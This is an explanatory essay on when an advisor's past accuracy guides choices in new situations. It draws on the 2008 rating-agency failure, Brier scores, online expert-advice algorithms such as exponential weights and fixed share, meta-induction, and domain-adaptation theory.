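# Why an advisor's track record can fail as a guide in unprecedented situations

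## Choosing an advisor on a question none of them has been tested on

People who cannot judge a question themselves often rely on an advisor who can, and when advisors disagree, people commonly choose between them by past accuracy. Investors compare fund managers by their returns, weather services compare forecasting models by their errors, and some software now picks between AI models by their scores on earlier tasks. This clearly makes sense when new questions resemble old ones, but it is much harder to say how useful past accuracy is when the question is unlike any the advisors have answered before, as with a new virus or a new kind of financial product.

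The American mortgage market before the crash of 2008 is a case of the second kind. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the issuer is to pay, with triple-A as the safest grade. One of them, Moody's, had done so since 1909. In the 2000s banks brought the agencies a newer product, the collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a security made of slices of other securities, which in turn pooled home loans. The agencies rated many CDO slices triple-A. Jamie Mai and Ben Hockett, who ran a small investment firm called Cornwall Capital, thought these ratings were dangerously overoptimistic and told the American securities regulator so, according to FCIC's *The Madness*, a chapter in the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for the US government. So for an investor who could not analyse the loans, the opposing views came from a grader with nearly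 a century of ratings and a small firm with no ratings history. Investors often took the agencies' view and did no credit analysis of their own, according to FCIC's *The CDO Machine*, another chapter of the report.

The rating agencies' long history was mostly with other kinds of debt. Moody's estimated a CDO's chance of default almost entirely from its own earlier ratings of the securities inside it, without examining the underlying home loans. The agencies also assumed that house prices would behave much as they had over the previous two decades, the forecaster Nate Silver said in an interview on the website of the public radio station WCBE. The FCIC reports that Scott Simon of PIMCO, one of the country's largest investment funds, told an industry conference that the agencies' methods were too lax, particularly because they were being applied to new types of loan with little or no performance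 history. Armand Pastine, of the CDO manager Maxim Group, replied that the managers who stayed in the business were doing it right. Two of Maxim's eight mortgage CDOs later defaulted on interest payments, and the other six fell to junk status, including the parts that had started as triple-A.

Moody's earned a fee that grew with the size of each deal, and Mai and Hockett complained of widespread gaming of the ratings, so some of the failure probably came from incentives and would have happened with familiar loans too. The case was also chosen in hindsight. The commission interviewed Cornwall because Cornwall turned out to be right, and such reports leave out small firms whose alarms came to nothing. The case shows that the advisor with the better record can do worse on a new kind of question, but not how often this happens.

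### Terms and scoring

Here, an *advisor* is any person, model or method whose answer one might adopt, such as a rating agency or a rule of thumb. To *defer* to an advisor is to adopt its answer in place of one's own judgment. An advisor's *track record* is the set of its scored answers to past questions with known outcomes. Each answer is scored with a *loss*, a number that measures how bad the answer was, from 0 for right to 1 for wrong.

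Someone with several advisors can also combine their answers. Each advisor's *weight* is its share of the influence on the combined answer. The usual method is a weighted average of the advisors' probabilities. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) traces this idea to work by the statistician Mervyn Stone in the early 1960s. If one advisor puts the chance of a default at 90% and another at 20%, weights of three quarters and one quarter give 72.5%. Deferring fully to the first advisor means giving it a weight of 1.

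A *regime* is a set of conditions under which an advisor's chance of error stays roughly the same. A change in conditions can create a new regime for one advisor but not for another. When house prices stopped rising, a model that assumed they would keep rising entered a new regime, while an analyst who read individual loan files might have gone on being right about as often as before. *Transfer* means that accuracy measured in one regime carries over to another.

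The loss is easy to assign for yes-or-no answers. Probabilities need a finer measure, and the standard one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The advisor's record is the average score over all its forecasts. Lower is better, though some writers flip the scale. Huang, in *Track Records*, defines a track record as a running average of Brier scores in which 1 is perfect.

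The score comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a short paper from the US Weather Bureau. The original version adds up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and every figure is double the one used here. Brier was after a score that forecasters could not improve by "playing the system", that is, by announcing something other than what they believed. A line of algebra shows why this one works. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* and states *q*, the expected loss is

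*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term on the right depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes the probability is 90% but says 100% to sound decisive expects a loss of 0.10, compared with 0.09 if they had said 90%.

The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), matters more for choosing advisors. A forecaster whose only skill is knowing how often it rains locally, and who states that frequency every day, has an average loss of 0.21 where it rains on three days in ten and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. The second score looks much better only because rain is rarer there. An average loss depends on the questions as well as the advisor, so the same number can reflect skill on one set of questions and no skill on another.

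An average can also hide a systematic fault. Brier sorted 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability and found that when forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. It did rain more often when they gave higher probabilities, but their most confident forecasts were poorly *calibrated*, meaning that the stated probabilities didn't match how often it rained.

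### Two inferences in one sentence

Suppose two advisors, A and B, have answered the same 1,000 questions, all from one regime. A got 100 wrong and B got 300 wrong. They now disagree about a question of a new kind. The argument "A has been better, so trust A now" has two parts that need different evidence.

One part of the inference is from the sample to A's underlying error rate in the old regime. A may have been lucky on its thousand questions. If errors are independent, the standard error of a measured rate *p* over *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 0.95 percentage points for A and 1.45 for B. Two standard errors either way give approximate 95% intervals of 8 to 12% for A and 27 to 33% for B, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the gap. With the same error rates on only 100 questions, the intervals would be roughly 4 to 16% and 21 to 39%. On 10,000 questions, A's would be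 about 9.4 to 10.6%. The uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of questions, so a hundred times the data makes the estimate ten times as precise.

The other part goes from the old regime to the new one, and here more data of the same kind does nothing. The total mistake in using A's measured rate as a forecast of A's new rate splits into two pieces:

new rate − measured rate = (old rate − measured rate) + (new rate − old rate).

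The number of past questions affects only the first bracket. Another way to see it is to compare two hypotheses. On one, A will go on erring 10% of the time under the new conditions. On the other, A will err 60% of the time. Both put A's error rate in the old regime at 10%, so both fit the 1,000 old answers equally well, and those answers cannot favour either. A million old answers would not help. (A record that spans several past changes of regime is different, because then the scores before and after each change are some evidence about transfer.)

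The track record still has some bearing on the new question. B becomes the better choice only if the change of regime raises A's error rate by more than 20 percentage points beyond any rise in B's. If novelty hurts both equally, A is still better, and if it reduces both to guessing, preferring A does no harm. Suppose the chooser gives probability *t* to both old error rates carrying over, 10% for A and 30% for B, and otherwise expects A's to jump to 60% while B's stays at 30%. A's expected error rate is then 10*t* + 60(1 − *t*) percent, which is below B's 30% whenever *t* is above 0.6. Going against the record therefore requires both a specific reason to think A is more exposed to the change than B and fairly serious doubt that the old rates carry over.

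One such reason is that an advisor can earn its lead by exploiting a regularity very efficiently, and then lose the most accuracy when that regularity breaks. McAndrew and colleagues report that statistical models typically beat human intuition where data are plentiful and structured, but that the models' accuracy can suffer where data are sparse, missing or changing fast, while people can still draw on loosely similar experience. If A is a statistical model and B a person, A may have earned its lead under the conditions that favor models. Even if A remains at least as accurate as B, both may be less accurate than before. An investor who picks A when both advisors are no better than a coin flip hasn't chosen wrongly, but would make a large mistake by betting as if A were right nine times in ten.

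For someone who cannot follow the subject, the record also has a practical advantage over most other evidence, because laypeople can often check outcomes themselves. Someone who cannot check the astronomy behind an eclipse prediction can still see whether the eclipse happens. This is part of why Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests that track records may be a novice's best evidence. But the advantage is easy to overstate. Huang points out that laypeople seldom see more than a fraction of an expert's past beliefs, and often could not tell whether they were right.

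### The reference class problem

This all assumes that one can tell whether the new question lies inside the old regime, but the data don't settle that. Every case belongs to many classes, and past frequencies differ from class to class. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, usually crediting Hans Reichenbach, and it applies to advisors' errors as much as to rain or defaults.

If the 1,000 questions were sorted into 800 from calm periods and 200 from turbulent ones, A's 100 errors might split into 40 on the calm questions (5%) and 60 on the turbulent ones (30%), while B might have erred on 250 (31%) and 50 (25%). The questions would then cover two regimes rather than one, and B would have the better record for a new question from a turbulent period. But that record would be weaker evidence, because 200 questions leave intervals of about 24 to 36% for A and 19 to 31% for B, which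 overlap heavily. Sorting further, by country or by type of loan, would make the remaining questions more like the new one but leave fewer of them. Only the new question itself is a perfect match, and no advisor has a score on it. The chooser therefore has to stop narrowing at some point, and where to stop depends on what they believe makes A and B go wrong.

So whether an advisor has been tested on a question rarely has a plain yes or no answer. Huang gives the example of an electric car maker who turns to electric helicopters. Success with cars is some evidence of ability with helicopters, since both use batteries and motors, but it doesn't show that the maker can keep an aircraft in the air. A similar question arises when superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, forecast events decades away, because most of the questions they got right resolved within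 about a year.

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, governments faced this problem with very little time. The United States and Britain grew increasingly sure that war was coming, while many European governments and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, stayed sceptical, according to NDTV's summary of a later Guardian investigation. The columnist Moustafa Bayoumi, in *America lied about the Iraq war. Then they weren’t believed about Ukraine*, attributes the disbelief largely to the intelligence failure that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The new warning belonged to two classes of intelligence. One was what American and British intelligence tells allies before a war, where Iraq was the most prominent case and gave good grounds for doubt. The other was the detection of Russian military preparations, to which Iraq was barely relevant.

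Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, gives a different explanation in an account that the Taipei Times (2026) published. He says the evidence was overwhelming and the Europeans "were just seized with the conviction that this simply made no sense." On that account, the Europeans were misled more by the class of events they had in mind, full-scale wars in twenty-first-century Europe, than by the messenger's record. Sullivan's own side had presented the evidence and had some interest in calling it overwhelming. The two explanations are compatible, and different governments may well have had different reasons.

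## What weighting advisors by past errors guarantees

Computer scientists have proved that following past success works when judged by total performance over many questions, even if the future does not resemble the past. But a method can have an excellent total and still give terrible advice just after conditions change. The theorems are therefore consistent with the point that a thousand old answers cannot show how an advisor will do under new conditions.

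The theorems belong to a field called prediction with expert advice, where an "expert" is any advisor in the sense used here. They limit *regret*, which is a person's total loss minus the total loss of the advisor who did best on the same questions. Someone with small regret has done nearly as well as if they had known from the start which single advisor to follow.

The simplest case is a group in which one advisor never errs, though nobody knows which. The chooser can follow the majority of the advisors who have been right every time so far. Whenever the chooser errs, at least half of those advisors have erred too, and the chooser stops counting them. With *N* advisors, the chooser therefore makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes, or nine with a thousand advisors. Real advisors all err sooner or later, and then this rule eliminates everyone. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth,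 1992) therefore reduces an advisor's weight after an error instead of removing the advisor, and follows the answer with more total weight.

This is safer, but the guarantee is weak. If each error halves an advisor's influence, the vote makes at most about 2.4 times as many mistakes as the best advisor, plus a small term that depends on the number of advisors. For advisors A and B from the earlier example, who got 100 and 300 of the same 1,000 questions wrong, the limit is 243 mistakes. No voting rule that always picks one side can guarantee fewer than twice the best advisor's mistakes. If two advisors disagree on every question, the vote could be wrong every time, even though one of them must be right at least half the time. Averaging the answers, or picking an advisor at random with probabilities equal to the weights, avoids this problem.

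### Exponential weights

Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, describe a gambler who keeps losing on horse races and lets his friends bet for him. He stakes the same total on every race and divides it among his friends according to how well each has done, hoping to finish the season about as well off as if he had given everything to the luckiest friend. Their algorithm achieves this for any bounded loss. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, use the following form of it.

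1. Give every advisor a score of 1.
2. When a question comes, divide each advisor's score by the sum of all the scores. This gives the advisor's weight. Average the answers using these weights.
3. When the outcome arrives, work out each advisor's loss on that question.
4. Multiply each advisor's score by exp(−*η* × loss) and go on to the next question.

An advisor with a total past loss of *L* therefore has a score of exp(−*ηL*). The learning rate, *η* (eta), sets how much each error counts. At *η* = 0.0745, a wrong answer lowers an advisor's score by about 7% and a right answer leaves it unchanged. If A's and B's errors are spread evenly, B's weight is 46% after ten questions, 18% after a hundred, and about 3 in 10 million after all 1,000.

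The proof that regret stays small follows the sum of all the scores, *W*. It starts at *N*. After *T* questions it is at least as large as the best advisor's score alone, which is exp(−*ηL**) if that advisor's total loss is *L**. Meanwhile, each question multiplies *W* by the weighted average of exp(−*η* × loss) over the advisors. An inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding says that this average is at most exp(−*ηm* + *η*²/8), where *m* is the weighted average of the losses themselves. The method's own loss is no larger than *m* provided that the loss is convex, meaning that averaging several answers never does worse than the average of their separate losses. (The Brier score has this property.) Writing *M* for the method's total loss, this gives

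exp(−*ηL**) ≤ *W* ≤ *N* exp(−*ηM* + *η*²*T*/8),

and taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound on regret:

*M* − *L** ≤ (ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*/8.

The method can lose heavily only when the advisors with most of the weight lose heavily, which sharply reduces *W*. But *W* can't fall below the best advisor's score, so the method can't lose much more than the best advisor does.

Raising the learning rate reduces the first term on the right, which is the loss from not knowing at the start who is best, but increases the second, which is the loss from reacting to errors that mean little. The sum is smallest at *η* = √(8 ln *N*/*T*), where the bound becomes √((*T*/2) ln *N*). For two advisors and 1,000 questions, *η* is 0.0745 and the bound is 18.6, so a chooser using this method would lose at most 118.6 if A loses 100. The bound grows slowly with the number of advisors, reaching 59 for a thousand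 and 83 for a million. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi add that no method can improve on this bound in general.

This tuning requires knowing the number of questions in advance. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) shows that without that knowledge, a learning rate that falls over time still keeps regret to at most √(*T* ln *N*), which is 26 instead of 19 in the example. For some losses the guarantee is much tighter. With the Brier score, Vovk (2007) proves in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* that a different way of combining the answers keeps total regret to at most (ln *N*)/2, or 0.35 for two advisors, however many questions there are.

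Littlestone and Warmuth make no probabilistic assumptions about how outcomes arise, so their bounds hold for the worst possible sequence of questions and answers. Freund and Schapire even allow an adversary to set the losses after seeing how the gambler has divided his money. A guarantee this general is possible only because regret compares the method's losses with those of the best advisor. If every advisor does badly, the method may do just as badly and still have no regret. The proof does require that losses stay between 0 and 1, that every advisor answers every question, and that each outcome arrives before the next question.

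### When the best advisor changes

Suppose that conditions reverse after question 1,000, so that A is now always wrong and B always right. B starts this period with 200 more errors than A and a weight of about 3 in 10 million. The gap shrinks by one error per question, so the two weights are equal only after 200 questions. Until shortly before then, A has nearly all the weight. The method's loss over those 200 questions is the sum of A's weights, about 191.

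By then A and B have 300 errors each. The method lost between 109 and 119 on the first 1,000 questions, depending on the order of the errors, so its total is between 300 and 310. With *η* still at 0.0745, the bound for 1,200 questions allows a regret of 20.5, and the actual regret is at most 10. The guarantee therefore holds, but someone who followed the method through the new regime got 191 of 200 questions wrong, even though an advisor who got all 200 right was available throughout.

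Changing the learning rate does not bring the crossover forward, because the weights are equal only when the total losses are equal, and that takes 200 questions whatever the rate. A very low rate would reduce the loss on the new questions only because the method would have learned so little beforehand. At *η* = 0.001 the method loses about 105 of the 200 new questions instead of 191, but it also loses about 195 of the first 1,000, so its total is again about 300. Vovk's tighter bound would limit the total loss to 300.35, but a method that met it would still lose nearly all of the last 200.

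van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, found the same pattern in real data. They had two simple statistical models predict Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. One model looked only at the previous character and the other at the previous two. The second has more to learn, so it was worse for about the first 100,000 characters and better from then on. Standard Bayesian averaging, which amounts to exponential weights with a logarithmic loss, went on following the first model until about character 310,000, because the second had to make up its whole early deficit first. Nothing about the novel had changed. The better model had simply needed more data, so an advisor's standing can go out of date even without a change in the world.

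### Keeping some weight on the losers

One remedy is to stop any advisor's weight from falling too far. Littlestone and Warmuth had already proposed a variant with a minimum weight, and proved that each change of best advisor then adds only a limited number of mistakes. In *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998), Herbster and Warmuth developed fixed share, the version now in common use. The paper compares the method's errors with those of the best *sequence* of advisors. Using A for the first 1,000 questions and B for the next 200, for example, would have produced 100 errors in all.

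Fixed share adds one step to exponential weights. After each ordinary update, every advisor gives up a small fraction of its weight, the switching rate, and the other advisors divide it equally. With two advisors and a switching rate of 0.001, B's new weight is 0.001 plus 0.998 times its updated weight. In the old regime, B's extra errors cost it about 1.5% of its weight per question on average, while the sharing returns about 0.001. The two balance when B's weight is about 6%. (This uses the formula in Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*. Another common version defines the rate differently, and 0.001 would then leave B about 3%.)

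Starting from 6% of the weight, B catches up with A about 35 questions after the reversal, and the method gets about 38 of the 200 new questions wrong instead of 191. But 6% of the weight stays on the worse advisor for as long as the old regime lasts, which causes about 12 extra errors per thousand questions. A switching rate of 0.01 would leave B with about a third of the weight and cut the recovery to eight or nine questions, but it would raise the extra errors in the old regime to about 67 per thousand. The best rate depends on how often the best advisor changes, which the person setting it usually doesn't know.

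The guarantees show the same tradeoff. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) gives a bound on extra errors for any number of switches, provided that the chooser sets both rates well in advance. For two advisors, 1,200 questions and one switch, the bound is about 98, compared with about 20 for ordinary exponential weights, which is measured only against a single advisor. The larger bound is still more useful to someone who expects a switch, because it limits total errors to 198, whereas the ordinary method made over 300.

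Adamskiy and colleagues instead compare the method's losses on any stretch of questions with those of the best advisor on that stretch. In the example, the ordinary method's regret over the last 200 questions is 191. Converted to losses between 0 and 1, their result implies that fixed share with a switching rate of 0.001 would have a regret of at most about 97 on any 200 consecutive questions, whatever came before. They also prove that no algorithm has a better set of worst-case guarantees of this kind than fixed share with suitably chosen rates, so a cleverer design could not remove the trade-off.

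### Advisors who answer only some questions

Another remedy is to let advisors stay silent outside their field. Freund, Schapire and colleagues, in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, call such advisors specialists, which are "asleep" when they give no answer. Their example is a program that sorts news articles into subjects such as politics or sport. Each specialist makes a prediction only when a particular word appears in the article. On each question, the algorithm averages the answers of the specialists that are awake and updates only their weights.

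Comparing the method with the single best advisor no longer makes sense here, because there may be no advisor who answered every question. One alternative is to compare the method with each specialist on the questions that specialist answered. For logarithmic loss, Adamskiy and colleagues show that the method's loss on those questions exceeds the specialist's by at most ln *N*.

Specialists can help with the reference class problem. Suppose again that 200 of the 1,000 questions came from turbulent periods, and that A got 60 of those wrong and B got 50 wrong. A chooser could enter each advisor twice, once as a specialist for calm periods and once as a specialist for turbulent ones. With the same learning rate, B would have about 68% of the weight on a turbulent question, although A made 200 fewer errors overall. But the chooser has to think of the categories and recognize which one a new question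 belongs to.

The guarantee is empty for a specialist in a regime that has never occurred, because it limits a difference between two sums over the questions the specialist answered, and there aren't any. In the version that *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) proves, every term is zero for such a specialist, so the theorem reduces to the statement that zero is no greater than zero. The algorithm still has to give the specialist some weight. Suppose A, B and a specialist C all start with a third, and C doesn't answer any of the first 1,000 questions. When C first answers, it still has a third, only because the chooser picked that number at the beginning, and A has nearly all of the rest.

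### Outcomes that arrive late

All these methods learn from outcomes, which in many fields take a long time to arrive. In 2002, Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich analysed a simple way to keep a guarantee when each outcome arrives only after the chooser has answered *d* further questions. The chooser rotates between *d* + 1 separate copies of the algorithm, so that each copy receives the outcome of its last question before it gets another. Each copy handles *T*/(*d* + 1) questions, and their regret bounds add up to √((*d* + 1)(*T*/2) ln *N*). A delay of 99 questions therefore makes the bound ten times as large. For A and B over 1,000 questions, it rises from 19 to 186, which is close to the whole gap between them.

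A delay also increases the number of mistakes after a reversal. Suppose the chooser runs a single copy of exponential weights and applies each outcome when it arrives, 100 questions late. For the first 100 questions after the reversal, the arriving outcomes still come from the old regime, so A's lead keeps growing even though A is now wrong every time. The two advisors' weights become equal only 300 questions after the reversal, and the method gets about 291 of those questions wrong. Fixed share also cannot begin to recover until the first outcome from the new regime arrives. When forecasts are about events decades away, the chooser may have to act on all of them before learning whether any was right.

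### The first new question

Even with immediate feedback, the chooser has no outcomes from the new regime when its first question comes. Suppose two advisors, A and B, disagree on a yes-or-no question, and the chooser has no basis for ranking them under the new conditions. Any rule, however complicated, follows A with some probability *q* and B with probability 1 − *q*. It therefore errs with probability *q* if A is wrong and 1 − *q* if B is wrong. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more, and the rule's worst case is no better than a coin toss.

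The same holds for stated probabilities. If the chooser says the chance of "yes" is *q*, the Brier score will be either *q*² or (1 − *q*)², and the larger of these is at least 0.25, the score for saying 50%. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) judges methods for yes-or-no predictions by how many more mistakes they are expected to make than the best expert on the worst-case sequence of questions. A single question is the shortest such sequence. For two advisors and one question, the exponential-weights bound is 0.59, which is too large to be useful. With the logarithmic loss that Adamskiy and colleagues use, an adversary can inflict the method's entire permitted regret on the first question by making every advisor wrong except one with no more than an average share of the weight.

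The repairs do not change this. When the reversal comes, exponential weights has practically all its weight on A and is almost certain to be wrong on the next question. Fixed share at a rate of 0.001 has 94% of its weight on A, so it errs with probability 0.94. Lowering that probability to a half would have required giving A and B equal weight all along, which in the old regime means being wrong 20% of the time instead of 10%, a large increase for limited protection on one question.

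Despite this worst-case result, a chooser who has good reason to think that A's accuracy carries over should usually follow A rather than toss a coin. That reason has to come from outside the theorem, for example from knowing how A arrives at its answers. Freund and Schapire's method lets the chooser use such knowledge to give the advisors unequal starting weights. An advisor with starting weight *w* contributes ln(1/*w*) to the bound instead of ln *N*, so the guarantee is stronger for advisors the chooser trusted more at the start.

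A chooser who notices that conditions have changed can throw away the old scores and start again. With equal weights and the same learning rate, the method would lose about 10 of the 200 questions after the reversal, compared with 38 for fixed share and 191 for exponential weights left running. A chooser who still leaned towards A and gave B only a fifth of the weight would face a bound of about 23 for those 200 questions if B turned out best. So recognizing the change promptly helps much more here than a better updating rule. The risk is a false alarm, which throws away a useful record. Restarting after question 1,000 when nothing had changed would add at most about 19 errors over the next thousand questions, so in this example a false alarm does much less harm than a missed change.

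### Meta-induction

These theorems are also part of a philosophical answer to David Hume, who asked in the eighteenth century what justifies conclusions drawn from experience. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) treats his question as the first explicit statement of the problem of induction. An argument that the future will be like the past because it always has been assumes its own conclusion.

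In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), the Austrian philosopher Gerhard Schurz accepts that nobody can show induction to be reliable without circular reasoning, but argues that something weaker is provable and is enough. Ordinary induction projects past patterns of events into the future. Schurz's *meta-induction* applies the same idea to methods of prediction, weighting every available method by its past success. The regret theorems show that, in the long run, meta-induction does at least about as well as the best of those methods, whatever the world is like. This holds even in a world where science fails and a fortune-teller is always right, because the meta-inductivist would notice the fortune-teller's success and gradually come to follow those predictions.

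That part is mathematics and does not assume that nature is uniform. The other part is the observation that ordinary inductive methods, such as those of science, have so far predicted better than their rivals. Since Schurz has an independent argument for favoring whatever has worked best, he concludes that people are justified in relying on science now. The argument avoids the circularity Hume complained of. If it works, it also gives a general reason to prefer the advisor with the better track record, even on unfamiliar questions.

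The argument is about the long run, which is a problem for someone facing one new question. A meta-inductivist would have followed A at question 1,001, and the theorem would have remained true despite the 191 errors that followed. Schurz replies, correctly, that the guarantee also limits the regret after any finite number of predictions, and that the limit is small when there are few methods and many predictions. With two advisors, the average regret per question is at most 0.19 after ten questions, 0.06 after a hundred and 0.02 after a thousand. But this average starts from the first question in the record, so someone who consults the advisors once, after a change, can lose everything on that question while the average barely moves.

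The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg thinks the argument comes close to a real justification of induction, with important qualifications. One is that it supports relying on inductive methods for now, but not committing to them permanently, since a different method may take the lead later. Another is that the observation about science assumes there is one scientific method of prediction, with a single record of success. A chooser who asks about A faces a smaller version of this problem, because a model that its makers have revised ten times may share only a name with the model that earned the early scores.

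The harder objection concerns which methods are compared. The theorems need a finite list, and the bound on regret grows with the length of the list. Eckhart Arnold, another critic, pointed out that no method can keep up with the best of infinitely many. Even a long finite list can be a problem. For example, ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sequences of answers. With one advisor for each sequence, one of them is sure to be right every time, but the chooser cannot know which one until the end. The bound on regret is then 5.9 errors out of ten, which is worse than guessing. Schurz answers that the methods people can consult are always finite in number and usually few. For practical purposes this seems a good answer, since nobody has access to an advisor for every conceivable sequence.

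But the list also changes over time. Sterkenburg argues that Schurz needs a stronger result, one that still holds as people invent new methods. A new method can be treated as a specialist that was inactive ("asleep") until it arrived, and compared with the others only from then on. The average regret still shrinks as long as the logarithm of the number of methods grows more slowly than the number of predictions. Schurz relies on a similar limit when he allows the list to grow. This is a reasonable solution for science as a whole, where a new theory can be tested over years of predictions. It helps less in an emergency, where the most relevant advisor may be a model built last week for that situation. Meta-induction weights methods by past success, and such a model has none, so its influence on the first decision depends entirely on the starting weight the chooser gives it.

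## How to tell whether a track record covers the new case

No updating rule helps with the first question after a change, so the chooser has to judge beforehand whether the old scores still apply. Several tests can help, though none is conclusive, and how useful they are depends on what is new about the question.

### Three kinds of novelty

Sometimes only the inputs are unfamiliar. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that name the animal in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. A camera at a new site has a different angle, lighting and background, but what makes an animal a zebra doesn't change. A program that recognizes zebras by their stripes should still work there, while one that associates them with a particular patch of grass may not.

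In other cases the link between inputs and outcomes changes, so the same evidence points to a different answer. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this with items that have a shape and a colour. The colour matches the right answer 98% of the time during training but only 2% of the time afterwards. A model trained in the standard way relied on colour, and its accuracy fell from almost 99% to 14%. A model that used only shape stayed at about 85% throughout. Before the change, the colour model had the better record by about 14 points because it relied on colour, and that same reliance caused its accuracy to collapse.

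A question can also be new because nobody will learn the answer in time, such as whether a store for nuclear waste will stay sealed for ten thousand years. More often, people learn only some of the answers, or learn them late. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) consider a program that reads some X-rays itself and sends others to a radiologist. Users can learn whether the radiologist was right only for the X-rays the program sent, and they may learn that late or not at all.

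The chooser can measure how unfamiliar the inputs are before any outcomes arrive. A change in how inputs relate to outcomes is harder to detect, because the new questions may look much like the old ones. When they do, the chooser can detect the change only from outcomes or from knowledge of the mechanism. If outcomes never arrive, the chooser has to rely on that knowledge and on comparisons with past cases.

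### A bound on the new error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on how badly a rule for answering yes-or-no questions can do in a new regime. In words, its new error rate is at most its old error rate, plus a measure of how far the inputs differ, plus a term for whether any one rule can do well in both regimes. In symbols, for any rule *h* in a given class,

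*ε*_new(*h*) ≤ *ε*_old(*h*) + ½*d* + *λ*.

The input gap, ½*d*, is the largest change between the two regimes in how often two rules in the class disagree. The joint error, *λ* (lambda), is the lowest sum of error rates in the old and new regimes that any single rule in the class achieves.

Let *h** be the rule with the lowest joint error. An advisor's error rate on new questions is at most the error rate of *h** on them plus the rate at which the advisor disagrees with *h**. That disagreement rate is at most the disagreement rate on old questions plus the input gap. The disagreement rate on old questions is at most the advisor's error rate on them plus that of *h**. Combining these three inequalities proves the bound.

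The chooser needs enough scored answers to estimate the old error, and the standard errors given earlier show how many. Estimating the input gap requires many new questions but no answers to them. Ben-David and colleagues mix old and new cases and train a program to tell them apart. The gap is close to zero if the program does no better than chance, and close to 1 if it always succeeds. A gap close to 1 makes the bound useless, because no error rate can exceed 1. (Strictly, the program must come from a class rich enough to mark the questions on which any two rules disagree.) A chooser without such a program could ask someone who knows the subject to sort undated questions into old and new. Both methods need many new questions, so neither works for a single unprecedented one.

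The joint error is the main difficulty. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that estimating it usually takes at least some answers from the new regime. It can be large even when the inputs have not changed. Without those answers, the chooser has to argue that the joint error is small. Ben-David and colleagues argue this for a spam filter that moves to a new user. The new user gets different email, but people mostly agree on what counts as spam, so some single rule should work for everybody.

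Suppose that A and B had error rates of 10% and 30% on the old questions and disagreed on 34% of them, and that they disagree on 50% of the new ones. If they are the only two rules in the class, the input gap is 0.16. If A is always right on the new questions and B is wrong on half of them, the joint error is 0.10 and the bound on A's new error rate is 36%. If B is always right and A is wrong on half, the joint error is 0.30 and the bound is 56%. The chooser sees the same unanswered questions in both cases, so they can't tell which bound applies.

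The bound is also only an upper limit, and a large input gap sometimes does no harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses a kind of AI model for tables of data that gives the same answer for every input far enough from familiar ones. On forest data from unfamiliar elevations, this made the model inaccurate. On income data, it helped. The unfamiliar group was women, fewer of whom had high incomes in that dataset, so answering "low income" every time was more accurate than the model's usual predictions. An input gap is therefore a reason to investigate further, but not enough to reject the advisor.

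Once a few outcomes from the new regime arrive, the chooser can score advisors on a weighted mix of old and new errors. Ben-David and colleagues calculate the best weight from the size of the gap between the two regimes and the number of old and new outcomes. In their test on a program that judges whether a text is favorable, a weighted mix did better than old data alone, new data alone, or counting every case equally.

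### Advisors with equal scores

The input gap depends on how advisors disagree, and advisors with identical records can disagree widely. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a method of building models underspecified if it could have produced many different models that score equally well on familiar data. The score then doesn't determine which of these models the chooser gets.

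D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. In the standard model, infected people pass the disease on at a rate *β* and stay infectious for *D* days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, so early data can determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits both an infectious period of ten days with *β* = 0.2 and a period of two days with *β* = 0.6. But about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 1.5% in the second. In the two cases the researchers plot, the peaks differ by orders of magnitude. More early case counts wouldn't show which values are right, so epidemiologists narrow the range with other evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus and how many contacts people have.

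Large neural networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one image classifier, changing only the random numbers at the start. All of them scored close to 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and the small differences in their ordinary scores did not reliably predict which copies did best. On average, two copies disagreed on 25% of ordinary photographs of a certain set of objects, and on 51% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings.

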